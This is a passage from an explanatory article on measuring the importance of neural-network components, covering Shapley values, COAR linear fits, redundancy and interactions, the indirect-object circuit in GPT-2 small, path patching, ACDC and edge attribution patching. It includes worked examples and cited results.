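Removing filters one at a time cannot show how to divide the 17.4 points that VGG-16 lost on "ski resort" among the four filters, because the effect of losing one filter depends on which others still work. Two methods therefore remove filters in many combinations. One, from game theory, averages each filter's effect over the combinations. The other fits a simple formula that predicts the network's output from the list of missing filters. Both give each filter a single weight, and a network small enough to work out by hand shows what that weight means.

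### Three units worked by hand

Suppose a network has three units, A, B and C. It outputs 1 if C is present along with at least one of A and B, and 0 otherwise. For instance, A and B could be snow detectors and C a mountain detector. Three of the eight possible combinations of units give an output of 1: A with C, B with C, and all three together.

Removing one unit at a time gives A and B weights of 0, since either one can produce a 1 with C. Removing C changes the output to 0, so C gets a weight of 1. Someone who saw only these weights would conclude that the network ignores snow, although it needs at least one snow detector to output 1.

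In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a different rule for dividing a team's winnings. To apply it to a network, all units are removed and then restored one at a time, and each is credited with the change it makes. A unit's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Unit that turns the output to 1 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
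| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C changes the result in four of the six orders, and A and B in one each. The Shapley values are therefore 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C.

A third option is to remove units at random many times, record the output, and fit a linear formula to the results:

$$\hat{y} = b + w_A x_A + w_B x_B + w_C x_C$$

Here $x_A$ is 1 if A is present and 0 if it is missing, and likewise for B and C. Suppose a researcher keeps each unit with probability $p$, independently of the others, and chooses $b$ and the weights to minimize the average squared error. Because the removals are independent, each unit's best weight is the average output when it is present minus the average output when it is missing.

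With A present, the output is 1 whenever C is present, which has probability $p$. Without A, both B and C have to be present, which has probability $p^2$. With C present, the output is 1 unless A and B are both missing, and without C it is always 0. So

$$w_A = w_B = p - p^2, \qquad w_C = 1 - (1-p)^2$$

Keeping each unit half the time gives 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 for A and B, and 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 for C. Keeping each unit 90 per cent of the time gives 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 for A and B, and 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 for C.

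| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one unit at a time | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Linear fit, each unit kept 50% of the time | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Linear fit, each unit kept 90% of the time | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

Every row is correct, but no list of weights can represent "A or B". If weights add up, the loss from removing A and B together must equal the sum of the losses from removing each alone. In this network, removing either one alone causes a loss of 0, but removing both causes a loss of 1. The rule also can't be recovered from the weights, because a network that only adds 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C has the same Shapley values.

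### Why Shapley values

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied Shapley's rule to the convolution filters of image networks. Their formula for the value of filter $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ filters, $S$ is any group without filter $i$, and $V(S)$ is the network's performance when only the filters in $S$ work. The binomial coefficient is the number of groups of a given size, so the formula averages the filter's effect over the groups of each size, then averages those results over the sizes. For unit A in the small network, the average effect is 0 when A joins no other units, 1/2 when it joins one (0 with B, 1 with C) and 0 when it joins two. The average of 0, 1/2 and 0 is 1/6, as before.

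The argument for this formula is that no other satisfies four reasonable requirements:

- The values add up to the whole performance that the filters account for.
- A filter that never changes the performance, whatever else is present, gets 0.
- Two filters that are interchangeable in every group get the same value.
- If one performance measure is the sum of two others, each filter's value is the sum of its values on those two.

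The proof writes any performance measure as a sum of bonuses, each added only when every member of some group is present. The three-unit network has a bonus of 1 for A and C, 1 for B and C, and −1 for all three, without which the full network would score 2. The second and third requirements force each bonus to be split equally among the members of its group, and the fourth lets us add up the shares. A gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and C gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. This splitting loses the logic of the network, since A receives half of a bonus that also requires C, but A's final value does not show that dependence.

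The first requirement matters more than it appears to in the three-unit network. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, built a network of four hidden units that outputs the larger of two numbers between 0 and 10. One unit supplies half the sum of the two numbers. Two more supply half the difference between them, one when the first number is larger and the other when the second is. The fourth has no effect on the output. Removing every unit raises the average squared error from 0 to 50. The Shapley values divide this into 37.5 for the sum unit, 6.25 for each difference unit and 0 for the fourth. Removing the units one at a time raises the error by only about 29.2, 2.1, 2.1 and 0, which leaves out the third of the total that appears only when units are removed together.

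Ancona and colleagues wanted a way to choose which units to delete to make a network smaller. Ranking units by the size of their parameters, or by how often they are active, failed to pick out the useless fourth unit, because neither measure reflects what happens to a unit's output afterwards. They interpret a unit's Shapley value as the expected rise in error from removing it when a random set of other units is already gone.

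### Estimating the values for 17,216 filters

Ghorbani and Zou ran their main test on Inception-v3, a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It has 17,216 filters before its final layer. The exact formula would require testing every possible group of filters, and the number of groups has 5,183 digits, so they used three shortcuts to estimate the result.

Ghorbani and Zou first sampled random orders of the filters. In each order, they removed the filters one by one, replacing each filter's output with its average over a set of images. The drop in accuracy when a filter is removed is one measurement of its effect, and the average of these measurements over many random orders approaches the filter's Shapley value.

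Next, they stopped each sequence of removals early. Inception-v3 hardly works once about 10 per cent of its filters are missing, so removing more can do little further harm, and they counted the effect of those later removals as zero. This cut the computation roughly tenfold.

The last shortcut came from the theory of multi-armed bandits, which concerns how to divide a limited number of trials among options of unknown value. Ghorbani and Zou wanted only to identify the 100 most valuable filters, so they kept a margin of error for each filter's value and took new measurements only for filters whose margin still included the hundredth-highest value. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this method needed 8.7 per cent as many measurements as plain sampling, and the values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988. The estimate for Inception-v3 still took about 45 million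 passes through the network and 21 hours on 100 machines.

### What the top filters do

Most filters had values close to zero, but a few had large ones. On images that Ghorbani and Zou had not used for the estimates, removing the top 10 filters lowered the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74 to 38 per cent. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent, and removing the top 30 to chance level. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

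This result differs from the one for the scene classifier, where removing 20 filters destroyed the recognition of ski resorts but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Bau and colleagues chose those filters from a late layer for their effect on one class, whereas Ghorbani and Zou ranked filters from the whole network by their effect on all classes at once. More of their top 100 were in early layers, whose output all later layers depend on. Many responded to simple properties such as colour and texture. As with any weight based on overall accuracy, a filter that matters for only one class still gets a weight near zero.

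Ghorbani and Zou therefore repeated the estimate for single classes, leaving out the fifth of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For each of the four classes they present, removing the top 40 filters badly damaged recognition of that class without affecting the others much. Removing filters in order of Shapley value did damage faster than following any of several alternative rankings, including one based on removing each filter alone. For "carousel", accuracy fell to 20 per cent after 10 filters were removed and 8 per cent after 20, compared with 64 and 40 per cent when the filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method.

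Some of these filters were easy to interpret, such as one for diagonal stripes that mattered for "zebra". One of the critical filters for "dumbbell" responded to dumbbell shapes, and another responded to people with bare arms, which is probably useful because photographs of dumbbells often show someone holding them. A high value shows that the network relies on a filter, but not whether that reliance is justified.

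Any performance measure can serve as $V$, and the ranking of the filters depends on which one is used. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet to tell men's faces from women's and measured its accuracy on a test set with balanced groups. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7 to 81.9 per cent. They also looked for the filters in Inception-v3 that make it easy to fool with tiny changes to a picture. Removing 16 filters reduced the success rate of such an attack from nearly 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 74 to 67 per cent. An attacker who knew about the change could still design new pictures that fooled the network. In Inception-v3, the filters' values for accuracy and for vulnerability had a rank correlation of only 0.3.

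More recently, *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) used the ranking to stop a network forgetting earlier tasks, rather than to explain its decisions. The network was trained on a series of tasks, and the filters with the highest values were frozen after each one. After ten tasks made from ImageNet, it reached 41.3 per cent accuracy, slightly better than a method that stores 20,000 old images for retraining. For this purpose, the ranking only has to pick a good set of filters, and how they work together makes no difference.

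### Predicting one image's score from random removals

Ghorbani and Zou used Neuron Shapley to compute global weights. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) sought local weights, which explain a network's output on a single image. Their method, COAR, applies the linear fit from the three-unit network on a much larger scale.

For one image, the procedure is as follows:

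1. Choose a random 5 or 10 per cent of the network's components and set their parameters to zero.
2. Run the damaged network on the image and record the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.
3. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with new random choices.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the margin from the list of components that were left in place.

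If $R$ is the set of removed components, the formula is

$$\hat{f}(R) = b + \sum_{i \notin R} w_i$$

and the coefficient $w_i$ is the weight of component $i$ for that image. A positive weight means that the component tends to help the correct answer. The margin is a logit difference, but the rival answer can change from one run to the next, since damage may turn a different class into the closest competitor.

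Shah and colleagues then tested the weights on new random removals. For each image, they calculated the correlation between predicted and actual margins, then averaged it over the test images. For comparison, they made the same predictions with weights obtained by removing each component alone, and with weights computed from gradients, which estimate a removal's effect without carrying it out.

| Network | Components | Share removed | Random removals used for the fit | COAR | One at a time | Best gradient method |
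|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small pictures in 10 classes | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, ImageNet | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The components are filters in the first two networks and rows of parameters in the transformer. COAR made the best predictions in all three. Removing 5 per cent of ResNet-50's filters means removing 1,136 at once, and weights from single removals are a poor guide to the effect because they come from a network that is otherwise intact. The method also worked on GPT-2, a language model that Shah and colleagues divided into 64,512 components. On short children's stories, its predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the real margins when 1 per cent of the components were removed.

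A correlation of 0.65 means a linear formula accounts for 0.65², or about 42 per cent, of the variation in ResNet-50's margin. Some of the rest is estimation error, since the fit determines 22,720 weights from 100,000 noisy runs, and the remainder comes from interactions between filters.

Even a much higher correlation would not establish how a network works. In the three-unit network, the fit to random removals that keep each unit 90 per cent of the time has a correlation of 0.96 with the true output. But when A and B, the two snow detectors, are both missing and C is present, the fit predicts 0.83, while the true output is 0. That combination comes up in fewer than 1 per cent of the random removals, so the error hardly affects the correlation.

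### The case for a linear summary

Shah and colleagues call the linear form an "evident misspecification", because components in modern networks interact strongly. They defend it on practical grounds. The network's own computation is already a complete and correct account of how the components produce the output, but it doesn't help anyone understand the output. A useful summary has to be much simpler than the network, and a sum is about as simple as a summary can be. Experiments can test whether it is too simple, and the correlations show that it predicts a good deal.

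They also tested whether the weights could be used to change a network's behaviour on some target images while leaving it unchanged elsewhere. For each component, they compared the average weight on a few targets with the average weight on some reference images, relative to how much the weights varied. They then removed the components with the most extreme scores, without any further training. The table gives accuracy on the targets before and after the removal.

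| Aim | Components removed | Target accuracy before | Target accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make ResNet-50 forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 | 66% | 20% |
| Recognise waterbirds and landbirds on unusual backgrounds | 210 | 64% | 83% |
| Recognise blond hair on men, which was rare in training | 26 | 47% | 85% |
| Ignore a blue square planted in the training pictures of airplanes | 25 | 37% | 84% |
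| Stop CLIP from being misled by words added to a picture | 300 | 51% | 89% |

Most edits had small side effects. Removing the filters that hurt recognition of blond men lowered overall accuracy by 5 points, and the other edits lowered it by about a point or less. The last test targeted the weakness that made CLIP misclassify an apple with a paper label stuck on it. Shah and colleagues chose the components using pictures with text pasted in digitally, but the edit also worked on photographs of objects with real labels, raising accuracy from 54 to 86 per cent.

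Removing filters could also correct single mistakes. ResNet-50 labelled a picture of a ballpoint pen "keyboard", and removing three filters fixed this. The same method could correct any misclassified picture in the ImageNet validation set, one at a time, with a median drop of about 0.2 points in overall accuracy.

These edits are strong evidence that the weights pick out components that matter. COAR learned the weights from networks with over a thousand components removed, yet removing just the 3 or 26 components chosen by weight still had the intended effect. It is less clear that the edits explain the mistakes. Removing the three filters behind the "keyboard" error also lowered the margin by more than 5 on some pictures of crosswords and raised it by 3.6 on a picture of a T-shirt, so the filters were not specialised in confusing pens with keyboards. The weights show which three filters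 to remove to change the decision, but not what those filters detected in the picture of the pen.

### Averages over damaged networks

Shapley values and COAR weights both compare the network with and without one component, and average the difference over many versions of the network with other components removed. For Shapley values, every number of remaining components is equally likely, from none to all, whereas COAR always removes the same fraction.

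The three-unit network makes the relation exact. When each unit survives with probability $p$, the linear weight of A is $p - p^2$. Averaging this over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives

$$\int_0^1 (p - p^2)\,dp = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{6}$$

which is A's Shapley value. As $p$ approaches 1, on the other hand, the linear weight approaches 0, the weight from removing A alone. The four rows of the earlier table therefore differ only in how badly damaged the rest of the network is.

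In a large classifier, the two collections are more alike than their definitions suggest. Inception-v3 stops working once about a tenth of its filters are removed. In about nine out of ten random orders, a given filter is removed after that point and gets no credit. Its Shapley value therefore depends almost entirely on networks missing less than 10 per cent of their filters, which is close to the range COAR uses.

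The share of filters removed still affects the results. Shah and colleagues fitted their ResNet-50 weights with 5 per cent of the filters missing. When they tested the weights on networks missing 10 per cent, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.48. Weights fitted at 10 per cent did better on networks missing more filters and worse on networks missing fewer. No share is obviously correct, because removing very few filters hides redundancy, while removing many leaves a network that behaves less like the intact one whose decision needs explaining.

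Damaged networks can also use parts that the intact network did not. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, deliberately looked for such cases in VGG-16. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they removed neurons step by step while trying to preserve the output, but never removed a neuron that was inactive at the time. When 10 per cent of the neurons were left, about 69 per cent of those had been silent on the same picture in the intact network, and the removals had activated them. The procedure was designed to produce this result, but about 8 per cent of the neurons selected by a published method for finding those critical to a decision had also been silent in the intact network.

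Shapley values and COAR weights can credit a filter that was inactive when the network classified a picture, because both come from removing components in all layers at once. When earlier filters are missing, the inactive filter can become active and receive credit for helping. That credit is correct as an average over networks with components removed, but misleading as part of an explanation of the original decision.

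How components are removed seems to matter less for COAR. When Shah and colleagues halved the outputs of components in ResNet-18 instead of setting them to zero, the network kept working with more components affected. The predictions had a correlation above 0.75 for most shares of components affected between 1 and 40 per cent.

### Redundancy in numbers

Averaging over damaged networks is meant to reveal redundancy, and it partly does. A and B get no credit when they are removed one at a time, but each has a Shapley value of 1/6. This improvement shrinks quickly as the number of spares grows. Suppose the network needs C and any one of ten interchangeable snow detectors, instead of two. C gets the credit unless it is the first of the eleven units to be added, so its Shapley value is 10/11, or 0.91. The ten detectors share the remaining 1/11, which is about 0.009 each. In a linear fit with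 each unit kept 90 per cent of the time, a detector matters only if C is present and the other nine detectors are all missing. Its weight is $0.9 \times 0.1^9$, or about one billionth.

As a group, the ten detectors are just as necessary as C. But someone relying on the weights would judge the detectors the least important parts of the network and remove them first. A component can have a low weight because it is useless or because it has many substitutes, and these two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about how the network recognises a ski resort.

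Training can move a network towards one arrangement or the other. Ghorbani and Zou retrained SqueezeNet with dropout, which switches off random filters during training and so encourages redundancy among them. The filters' Shapley values moved closer to zero, and the network could lose almost half of its filters, starting with the least valuable, without much harm, but it still failed when it lost the 30 most valuable.

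In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in small networks that classify handwritten digits. They compared networks of 200 hidden neurons trained with and without a penalty on large parameters. With the penalty, accuracy depended almost entirely on a few neurons. Removing the 40 with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance level, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without the penalty, accuracy depended on more of the neurons, and was still about 50 per cent after the top 40 were removed.

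The same study estimated Shapley values for the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts language model, on three tasks: arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. The estimates used 1,000 random orders and took nearly nine days on one graphics processor. Dixit and colleagues tested the arithmetic ranking on school mathematics problems, of which the intact model solved about 65 per cent. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values, 27 per cent of the total, lowered accuracy by only 14 percentage points. Removing the most valuable expert lowered it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero.

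The 14 points are hard to attribute to anything. Removing the lowest-ranked expert slightly improved the score, but removing the lowest five lowered it by about 4 points, so some of these experts must have been useful. They might have contributed weakly, or they might have substituted for one another, so that the score fell only when several were removed. Dixit and colleagues write that the individual values don't reveal dependence or redundancy between units, and that the method identifies what each unit contributes but not how.

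When filters are removed, the rest of the network can also produce a plausible alternative output. When Dixit and colleagues removed a group of tooth-drawing filters from a network that generates faces, the people in the pictures smiled with closed lips. Removing a group for brown hair made their hair blond. In language models, the backup heads of GPT-2 small are a well-studied example of components that take over when others fail.

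### Interactions between components

Two components interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Redundancy is one kind of interaction. In the three-unit network, when C is present, removing A causes a drop of 0 if B is present and 1 if B is missing. The interaction is the difference between these two effects.

Interactions can reverse the sign of an effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports a case in a language model whose attention heads researchers had divided into a circuit and the rest. Ablating the heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was also ablated. Treating the circuit and the rest as two players in Shapley's game gives the outside heads a value of (1.44 − 1.08)/2 = 0.18. A reader could conclude from this value that the outside heads hardly matter,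 even though they help when the circuit is intact and do harm when it is ablated, and both effects are several times larger than the average.

Researchers often choose a group by scoring components one at a time and taking the highest scorers, but the effect of removing a group includes interactions that the individual scores don't measure. In the same experiment, on 860 of 1,000 pairs of prompts, ablating all the heads lowered the logit difference less than ablating only the circuit did.

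One remedy is to add terms for combinations to the linear formula. A term for A and C, for example, would count only when both are present. The three-unit network then has an exact description:

$$y = x_A x_C + x_B x_C - x_A x_B x_C$$

This formula expresses the rule "C, and A or B", which the list of weights does not. Terms for pairs alone are not always enough, because without the last term the formula would give 2 when all three units are present.

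*Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) applies this idea to networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The paper argues that COAR and similar methods capture independent effects but miss joint ones. Three quantities in a jet may be strongly linked in pairs, and those links look the same whether they come from one fluctuation involving all three or from three unrelated effects. Distinguishing these cases requires a term for the three quantities together.

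Joint terms for groups of filters are hard to estimate because there are so many of them. ResNet-50 has 22,720 filters, which form about 258 million pairs and nearly 2 trillion groups of three. Shah and colleagues needed 100,000 runs per image to estimate one weight for each filter, so nobody could estimate all the joint terms in the same way. Shah and colleagues suggest replacing the linear formula with decision trees or other non-linear models. Anyone fitting such a model would have to assume that most combinations don't matter, or start from a short list of components chosen on other evidence.

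## How GPT-2 small picks a name

One way to find a short list of components that work together is to trace a single behaviour backwards from the output, first to the components that feed directly into it and then to the components that feed into those. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interpretability in the Wild* for GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The circuit they found is among the most studied in the field.

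The task is to complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and the plausible wrong answer is the subject, "John". Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher on average than the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of the prompts.

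A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues concluded that the attention heads carry out roughly this procedure.

### From the repeated name to the answer

An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current token and another list called a key at every token so far. The better a token's key matches the query, the larger the share of attention that token gets, and the shares add up to 1. The head then copies a third list, the value, from each token in proportion to its share.

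In the example, the process begins at the second "John", where three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Their output records that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred. The same information also arrives by a longer route. Two previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went". Four induction heads at the second "John" can then find "went" by matching that information. Induction heads normally help a model continue a repeated sequence, but here their output acts as a pointer to the first "John".

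At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) put about half their attention on the second "John" and copy what the earlier heads wrote there. Their output changes the queries of three name mover heads, also at "to", so that these heads attend less to "John". The name movers put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" on average, and they raise the score of whatever name they attend to.

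The full circuit has 26 heads. The labels in the table give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.

| Role | Heads | Where they act |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" |
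| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" |

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from altered prompts. Let $p$ be 1 if the position information is unchanged and −1 if it points to the other name's position. Let $t$ be 1 if the name information is unchanged, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name, and −1 if it concerns "Mary". The results fit a simple sum, with an average error of 7 per cent of the normal logit difference:

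$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself. With both reversed, the formula predicts −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it normally favours "Mary". Here, adding the two weights closely predicts the combined effect, and the weights also describe the information the heads pass on.

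### Path patching

Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect along every route from the head to the output. Wang and colleagues needed to know which heads feed directly into which others, so they devised path patching, which changes a head's output along chosen routes only. They paired each prompt with one that has the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". The second prompt has no right answer because no name repeats.

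To measure how S-inhibition head 8.6 affects the query of name mover 9.9, for example, a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give head 8.6 its output from the three-name prompt and hold all other heads at their original outputs. Let the neurons respond as normal.
3. Record the query that head 9.9 would compute in this run.
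4. Run the original prompt once more, insert the recorded query into head 9.9, and let everything after it run as normal.
5. Compare the logit difference with its original value, and average the change over many pairs of prompts.

Holding the other heads fixed in the second step blocks every route through them, so the change can reach head 9.9 only through the running sum and any layers of neurons on the way.

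Wang and colleagues started at the output, patching the direct route from each of the 144 heads to the final scores. Patching clearly lowered the logit difference for three heads, which they called name movers, and raised it for two others. They then found the S-inhibition heads by patching routes into the name movers' queries, the duplicate-token and induction heads by patching routes into the S-inhibition heads' values, and the previous-token heads by patching routes into the induction heads' keys.

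Path patching identifies which heads matter but not what they do, so each role needed its own test. To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the model's representation of a name from early in the network and passed it through the parameters that determine what a head writes. For the name movers, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The evidence for some other roles is weaker. On sequences of random tokens repeated once, heads 0.1 and 3.0 behaved as duplicate-token heads should, but head 0.10 did not.

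### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A plausible explanation of the 26 heads could still be wrong or incomplete, so Wang and colleagues proposed three tests, which later work has widely adopted in some form. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference. They ran a circuit alone by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on three-name prompts of the same template.

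Faithfulness compares the circuit with the model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = |3.56 - 3.10| = 0.46$$

The circuit thus keeps 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Later studies usually express faithfulness as a ratio:

$$f = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

Here $F(\varnothing)$ is the result with every component patched or ablated, so $f$ is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for a perfect match.

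The tests behind the 87 per cent figure left all the neurons running, but when Wang and colleagues ablated every layer of neurons after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The heads therefore depend on neurons whose role in the task remains unexplained.

A faithful circuit can also omit a spare. In the network with two snow detectors and a mountain detector, a circuit containing only one of the snow detectors is perfectly faithful. But if that detector is missing from both the circuit and the full network, the circuit outputs 0 while the network still outputs 1. Completeness requires that the circuit and the model respond alike to such damage, so this difference should be small for every set $K$ of components in the circuit:

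$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

The symbol $\setminus$ means "without". If $K$ is the whole circuit, the test becomes whether the behaviour disappears when the circuit does.

There are too many possible sets $K$ to test them all. When Wang and colleagues chose $K$ at random or removed all heads with one role, the differences were small. But when they built up $K$ one head at a time to find the worst case, the differences reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's normal logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several roles, and nobody could say what the heads had in common. So the circuit is clearly incomplete, but we can't tell from the test what is missing.

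Minimality checks for passengers. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ whose removal makes $v$ matter:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Every head in the circuit changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the model's logit difference, which is a low bar.

Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, but removing heads at random or by role showed much more readily that it was incomplete. A good faithfulness score is therefore not enough to determine which of two circuits describes the model.

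The account did support one successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" lowered the average logit difference to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time. When the added sentence was about "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) later found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that the circuit is much worse at reproducing the model's mistakes on ordinary prompts.

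### Backup heads and negative heads

While checking whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they had found. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. When they repeated path patching on the ablated model, heads that had contributed little before now raised the score of the right name. They called eight of these heads backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers even in the intact model, while the others attend to both names equally or mainly to the subject.

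The ablation also changed the output of the two negative name movers, which attend to names as name movers do but lower the score of whatever name they attend to. Afterward, they lowered the right name's score less, and head 10.7 began to raise it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group of name movers adds 2.0 to the logit difference. When a researcher removes the group, backup heads add 1.2 and the negative heads subtract 0.6 less than before. The logit difference falls by only 2.0 − 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the group gets an importance weight of 0.2, a tenth of what it contributed in the intact model.

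A head's measured effect can even have the wrong sign. In one of the minimality tests, with heads 9.9 and 10.0 already missing from the circuit, removing the last remaining name mover, 9.6, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. That removal alone would make 9.6 look harmful, even though it copies the right name.

Negative heads create a further problem because removing one improves performance, so a search for components that help the model will leave it out. But these heads affect how confident the model is. Without them, the circuit had a logit difference of 4.07, higher than the full model's 3.56. Such a circuit gets the right name but exaggerates how strongly the model prefers it. Wang and colleagues speculate that negative heads help in training by limiting the penalty for confident mistakes.

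They also suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, which trains a model to cope with missing parts. But McGrath and colleagues observed compensation, which they called the Hydra effect, in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. Later work on self-repair traced some of the recovery to the final normalisation, as in the Pythia-160M case, rather than to backup heads.

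### Testing one edge at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents ACDC, a method that automates the patching part of this work. ACDC treats the model as a graph in which each edge carries one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges between its heads and layers of neurons if each head's query, key and value count as separate inputs.

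ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it takes the incoming edges in turn and replaces what an edge carries with its value from a second prompt. It then measures the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and those of the reduced graph. This quantity is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. If $H$ is the current graph and $H'$ is the graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge permanently when

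$$D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, H') - D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ is set by the researcher, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

In one run on the name task, ACDC kept only heads that belonged to the circuit found by hand. On another task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found. Its advantage is that it tests each edge with a real intervention and takes earlier deletions into account.

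Those deletions also bias ACDC against spares. In the snow-detector network, ACDC would delete the first snow detector it tested, because the other one still works, and then have to keep the other. The result is faithful but incomplete, and the order of testing determines which detector survives. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order changed their results. ACDC also missed the negative heads when it used the logit difference, and with KL divergence it found them only at very low thresholds.

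### Estimating all the edges at once

Running thousands of separate tests is slow even in a small model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) replaced them with edge attribution patching, an estimate from calculus, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

Consider an edge from component $u$ to component $v$. The input to $v$ is a sum, $r_v$, of the outputs of earlier components. Let $z_u$ be the output of $u$ on the original prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the second prompt. Patching this one edge changes the input of $v$ from $r_v$ to $r_v + (z'_u - z_u)$. If $M$ is now the logit difference as a function of that input, a Taylor expansion gives

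$$M(r_v + z'_u - z_u) = M(r_v) + (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\nabla_v M + \dots$$

where $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient, the rate at which $M$ changes with each number in the input of $v$. The importance weight of the edge is the original logit difference minus the patched one. Dropping the higher-order terms leaves

$$w_{u \to v} \approx (z_u - z'_u)\cdot\nabla_v M$$

The input of $v$ is a sum, so the gradient is the same for every edge that enters $v$. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust parameters, computes the gradients for all components. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the weights of all 32,000 edges.

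Syed and colleagues found that the estimates accounted for only 27 per cent of the variation in the exact effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. Ranking edges by these estimates was still better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand on two of three tasks, perhaps because a ranking only has to put the important edges near the top.

The estimate fails completely when the gradient is zero at the original prompt. This always happens with KL divergence, which is at its minimum when nothing has changed. It also happens with redundant parts. In the snow-detector network, a small change to one detector has no effect while the other is fully active, so both get a weight of zero.

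Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, corrected this with integrated gradients, the averaging method that CODEC uses for image filters. They blend the two prompts' embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the tokens enter the model, and average the gradient over $m$ blends:

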